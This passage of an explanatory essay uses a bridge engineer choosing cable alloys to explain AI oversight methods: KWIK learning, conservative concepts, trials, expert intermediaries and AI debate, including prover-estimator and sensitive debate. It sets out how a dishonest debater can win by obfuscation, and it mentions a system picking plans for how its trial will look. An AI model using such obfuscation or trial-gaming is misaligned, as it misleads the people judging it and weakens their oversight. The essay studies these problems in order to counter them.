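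The engineer can't do her part in step 4 because she doesn't know the true answer. The system can't rule out either reading, and asking her about another disputed alloy only gets another "I don't know". If she answers anyway and the system relies on her answer, it may rule out the correct reading. So the system has to keep both readings and leave the 60 alloys alone indefinitely.

The 940 candidates kept out of 1,000 include alloys that are unacceptable on both readings, so that figure makes the cautious rule's losses look smaller than they are. Suppose 90 alloys are acceptable on both readings and 850 on neither. Then 150 are acceptable on at least one reading, and the cautious rule gives up 60 of them, or 40%.

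The cost also grows with the number of ambiguities. If each one independently removes 6% of the candidates, the share that remains after *k* of them is 0.94ᵏ:

| Ambiguities | Share that remains | Candidates out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 940 |
| 10 | 54% | 539 |
| 50 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2 |

The ambiguities may not be independent. If they all concerned the same 60 unusual alloys, 940 candidates would remain however many ambiguities there were. Just 17 ambiguities would remove all the candidates if no two concerned the same alloy.

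It also matters which candidates the cautious rule removes. If disagreement is unrelated to quality, the best of 45 survivors would rank about 22nd among the original 1,000 on average, which may be good enough. But an alloy much stronger than any the engineer has used probably owes its strength to something unusual, and readings that agree about ordinary alloys are most likely to disagree about unusual ones. The rule may then remove the candidates that made the system worth using.

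### When the right reading is missing

A learner that answers only when it is certain may need a great many examples, even when somebody can supply the true answers. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a learner looking for a single good combination of *n* yes-or-no features. In the worst case, it isn't certain until it has seen 2ⁿ − 1 examples, which is more than a million for 20 features, whereas a learner that guessed "bad" every time would make only one mistake.

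The KWIK guarantee also requires the right hypothesis to be on the list. Suppose the engineer wanted alloys that her crew could weld on site, and neither reading includes that requirement. The two readings could give the same answer for 940 alloys and be wrong about hundreds of them. The algorithm detects a missing hypothesis only if the true answers eventually rule out every hypothesis on the list, and the engineer may never be asked about an alloy that would reveal the problem.

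The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) treats this as one of KWIK's main problems, because hypotheses have to be small enough for the learner to store and the real universe isn't. Taylor and colleagues cite a variant that can handle some missing hypotheses, but it may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features. The talk suggests a weaker requirement, a "grain of truth". The system may start with the wrong probabilities, provided it gives every hypothesis at least 1/*k* of the probability it should have. With *k* = 100, a reading that deserves 30% must get at least 0.3%. Early results suggested that a system could then do fairly well and avoid catastrophes in some settings, but a reading nobody thought of still gets zero probability.

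Adding more readings makes it more likely that the right one is on the list, but each addition can enlarge the region where the readings disagree. A system with fifty readings is safer than one with two partly because it can act in fewer cases.

### Staying close to the approved examples

A *conservative concept* deliberately leaves out unusual cases. MIRI uses the example of a robot that makes sandwiches. A toxic sandwich, or one the size of a house, may technically be a sandwich. A robot with a conservative concept of a sandwich would reject these, along with some good sandwiches that look odd.

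Arbital suggests checking whether a narrower boundary would fit the examples, and whether the approved cases share anything that the learned concept leaves out. A system that did this would find that all 20 alloys share the crystal pattern and would accept only alloys that have it. It would exclude the same 60 alloys as before, without having to list the candidate readings. It would also have some protection against a reading that such a list might omit. For example, if the engineer's crew can weld all 20 of her alloys, they can probably weld the alloys most like them.

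Any 20 alloys have a great deal in common. If half of all alloys have some feature, the chance that 20 unrelated ones all share it is about one in a million. A system that checked ten million independent features of this kind would find about ten that the approved alloys shared by chance. If it required new candidates to have all ten, only about one in a thousand would qualify. Someone therefore has to decide which shared features matter, and the engineer can't do that for features she has no concept of.

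Conservative choice also keeps any faults in the examples. In the earlier case where cables with the pattern sometimes snap without warning, a system that chose only cables with the pattern would accept that risk without asking anyone. Buying nothing is safe only if the bridge doesn't need new cables soon. If the old cables are already fraying, refusing every unfamiliar alloy may be the most dangerous choice.

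### Trying it on a small scale

The engineer can see that a cable has broken without having a concept of the pattern, so her verdict on it is informed. The system could have a workshop make cables from a few of the disputed alloys, load them in a test rig beside approved ones, and let her judge the results. A successful trial could bring back some of the alloys that were removed as a precaution.

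A trial of reasonable size can miss rare failures. If 60 cables all hold, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cables without a failure.

Delayed damage is harder to test for. A one-year trial won't reveal a crack that forms in the fortieth year. Engineers can speed up some kinds of damage, for example with a machine that applies forty years of traffic in three months. But if the cracks come from slow corrosion, the cable will have had only three months to corrode. To judge whether the test is fair, the engineer needs to know something about why cables crack, and may not.

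Some harms can't be tested for at a small scale because the trial itself could cause them. Someone who releases a few fast-breeding insects to see whether they spread can't recapture them if they do. Other harms appear only at full scale. For example, a trading strategy can work for one investor but cause a crash if everybody adopts it.

Trials also depend on the operator being able to see what went wrong. A good-looking trial is weaker evidence if the system chose the plan for how its trial would look, as with the vault camera that Christiano and colleagues describe. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano discusses a similar idea, in which an AI runs a company and is judged only by the company's profits. He has serious safety concerns about this and would rather reward a decision because people understand why it is good.

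### Asking a specialist

If the engineer has no time to learn the pattern, she could rely on somebody else who has learned it, much as patients rely on radiologists. A metallurgist might spend six months, or about 1,000 working hours, studying the system's examples and then answer queries for 500 bridge projects, which comes to two hours of study per project.

This approach would be less practical if every ambiguity needed its own training, since fifty ambiguities at six months each would take one person 25 years. The specialist also knows about metal but not what the engineer wants, so the engineer would still have to decide how much she values a warning before failure.

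She may not be able to check the specialist's reasons either. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) argues that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove in a reasonable time to a layperson who checks every step. Experts' concepts shorten their arguments, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than anything they can write down.

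A specialist may still help by dividing a large gap in expertise into smaller ones. In the interview, Christiano says that two experts can often debate in a way that convinces someone slightly less expert, but that society has a poor record when the gap is large. The system might convince the metallurgist, who might then convince the engineer. But a metallurgist trained only by the system may have learned its mistakes along with its concepts, and a second metallurgist trained the same way wouldn't provide an independent opinion.

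### Letting two advisers argue

In *debate*, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides who wins. The AIs narrow their disagreement until it concerns something the person can check. Suppose one AI claims that cables without the pattern crack more often. The other disputes the records, then one group of records, then a single inspection report, which the engineer looks up. She doesn't have to study the pattern, and each AI risks being checked on any claim it makes.

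A judge may need to read very little of a debate to decide it correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect only log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits. However, the debaters may need far more computation than any real system has.

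Christiano asks listeners to imagine an intelligent person who knows no calculus judging a debate between two quantum physicists about a particle accelerator. Christiano can imagine this working but calls it "an incredibly intimidating prospect". He is unsure whether debate favours true answers or just ones that are easy to defend.

Experiments so far have tested easier cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps a weaker judge recognise correct answers better than a single adviser does, but it used questions whose answers researchers could verify. In earlier experiments that it reviews, debate could beat a single adviser when the judge couldn't see the passage a question was about, because the debaters could quote it. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Quoting the passage wouldn't help a judge who lacked the concepts to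 understand it.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often win by *obfuscation*. The debater builds a long argument that contains a fatal error, but neither side knows where it is.

The recipe starts from an answer that may be false. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the procedure. If the answer is wrong and the debater makes ten such independent claims, the chance that all ten are true is one in 1,024. At least one is almost certainly false, but the debater doesn't know which, and so isn't hiding a known flaw that the opponent could expose.

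For example, when a large number is the product of two primes, quick tests can show that it has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but identifying a false one every time would amount to factoring the number.

The judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 steps with less than half filled in. If an argument has 60 steps and the judge is independently 99% sure of each, the chance that they are all correct is 55%. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

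### Rewarding honest uncertainty

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A *prover* divides its argument into a few smaller claims, and an *estimator* estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one claim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The prover divides that claim in turn, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim that a person can judge. The prover scores points for correctly identifying which way an estimate is wrong, and the stakes rise each round.

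Suppose one of five claims is false and nobody can tell which, so the estimator gives each a 20% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, and the estimate is then wrong by only 20 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to at most 4 points. A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails therefore gains little by hiding the flaw.

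This protection requires that an honest prover can answer all the smaller claims and that its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the claims' probabilities can't greatly change the conclusion. If every argument the prover can find is unstable, the method rejects its answer even when it is right. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. In the published proof, the estimator's computation grows as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims per round. For ten claims that is 2³⁰, or about a billion, so each round can have only a few. The proof constructs the estimator by consulting the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the researchers have since corrected.

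A newer method, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these limits. The defender answers each smaller claim. The challenger can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or pick a claim to examine next. The challenger picks at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and doesn't need to know which claim is false.

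Suppose an answer is right if most of 99 research papers support it. If a defender says that 66 do, but fewer than half really do, then at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. Checking one at random has about a one in four chance of exposing a false claim. If the defender says that only 50 papers support the answer, one false claim could be enough to make a wrong answer look right, and a random check would have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. The rules can forbid arguments that one false claim could overturn.

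Li and colleagues use ρ for a measure of sensitivity, which is about 4 for the argument with 66 papers. If an argument has *d* levels, one debate exposes a false answer with a probability of at least

1 / ρ*ᵈ*.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every claim would take about 9.5 billion checks (99⁵). Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question individually. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it uses only people's verdicts and has no access to how they reach them.

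These results favour arguments from many separate pieces of evidence over long proofs. The argument that "most of the old cables with the pattern held" can still work if a few records are mistaken, but a derivation of the metal's strength from atomic physics fails if any one of its hundred steps is wrong, so its ρ is 100.

Both methods also assume that the person judges the final claim correctly. If the advisers end up disagreeing about whether a particular alloy has the pattern, the engineer can't settle it. Debate can therefore help her only if the advisers can turn the difference into claims she understands, and the third premise of the pessimistic argument is that they can't. Even a perfect debate about what the pattern does wouldn't tell her whether she wanted it.

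### Approving what nobody can follow

Christiano describes the choice that remains when none of this works. In his example, an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and gives an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up many things AI could do for them.

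Some people would accept that loss. MIRI's talk expresses the hope that systems with limited tasks, such as curing cancer or building a million houses, could do enough to prevent global catastrophes. People could then develop more ambitious systems under less time pressure. In the interview, Christiano describes a similar view held by people who want an AI to perform a single "pivotal act" that greatly improves humanity's position. They think this wouldn't require an AI radically smarter than people or any action that people couldn't understand.

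Christiano himself doubts that careful developers will have so much freedom. He expects the first very capable systems to arrive in a world already full of others almost as good, so developers who go slowly would lose ground to those who don't. He thinks developers must either agree to hold back or find methods that make safe systems about as effective as unsafe ones. He guesses that perhaps a third of the problem would remain even without competition, because people want to get richer sooner.

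The bridge example supports both sides. Building codes can forbid untested alloys for everyone, so a careful firm doesn't lose contracts to a reckless one, but rival countries have no shared authority to enforce such a rule. The careful firm's disadvantage also grows with the number of ambiguities. After one, it can choose from 940 alloys, while a competitor that ignores the problem can choose from 1,000, an advantage hardly worth risking a scandal for. After fifty, the careful firm has only 45 alloys to choose from.

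Refusing can also be less permanent than Christiano suggests. The engineer can set the 60 alloys aside, hang a few test cables where a failure would hurt nobody, and reconsider the alloys in ten years. A competitor that used them immediately would have a ten-year lead if they proved sound, but would have to repair the bridges it had built in that time if they didn't.
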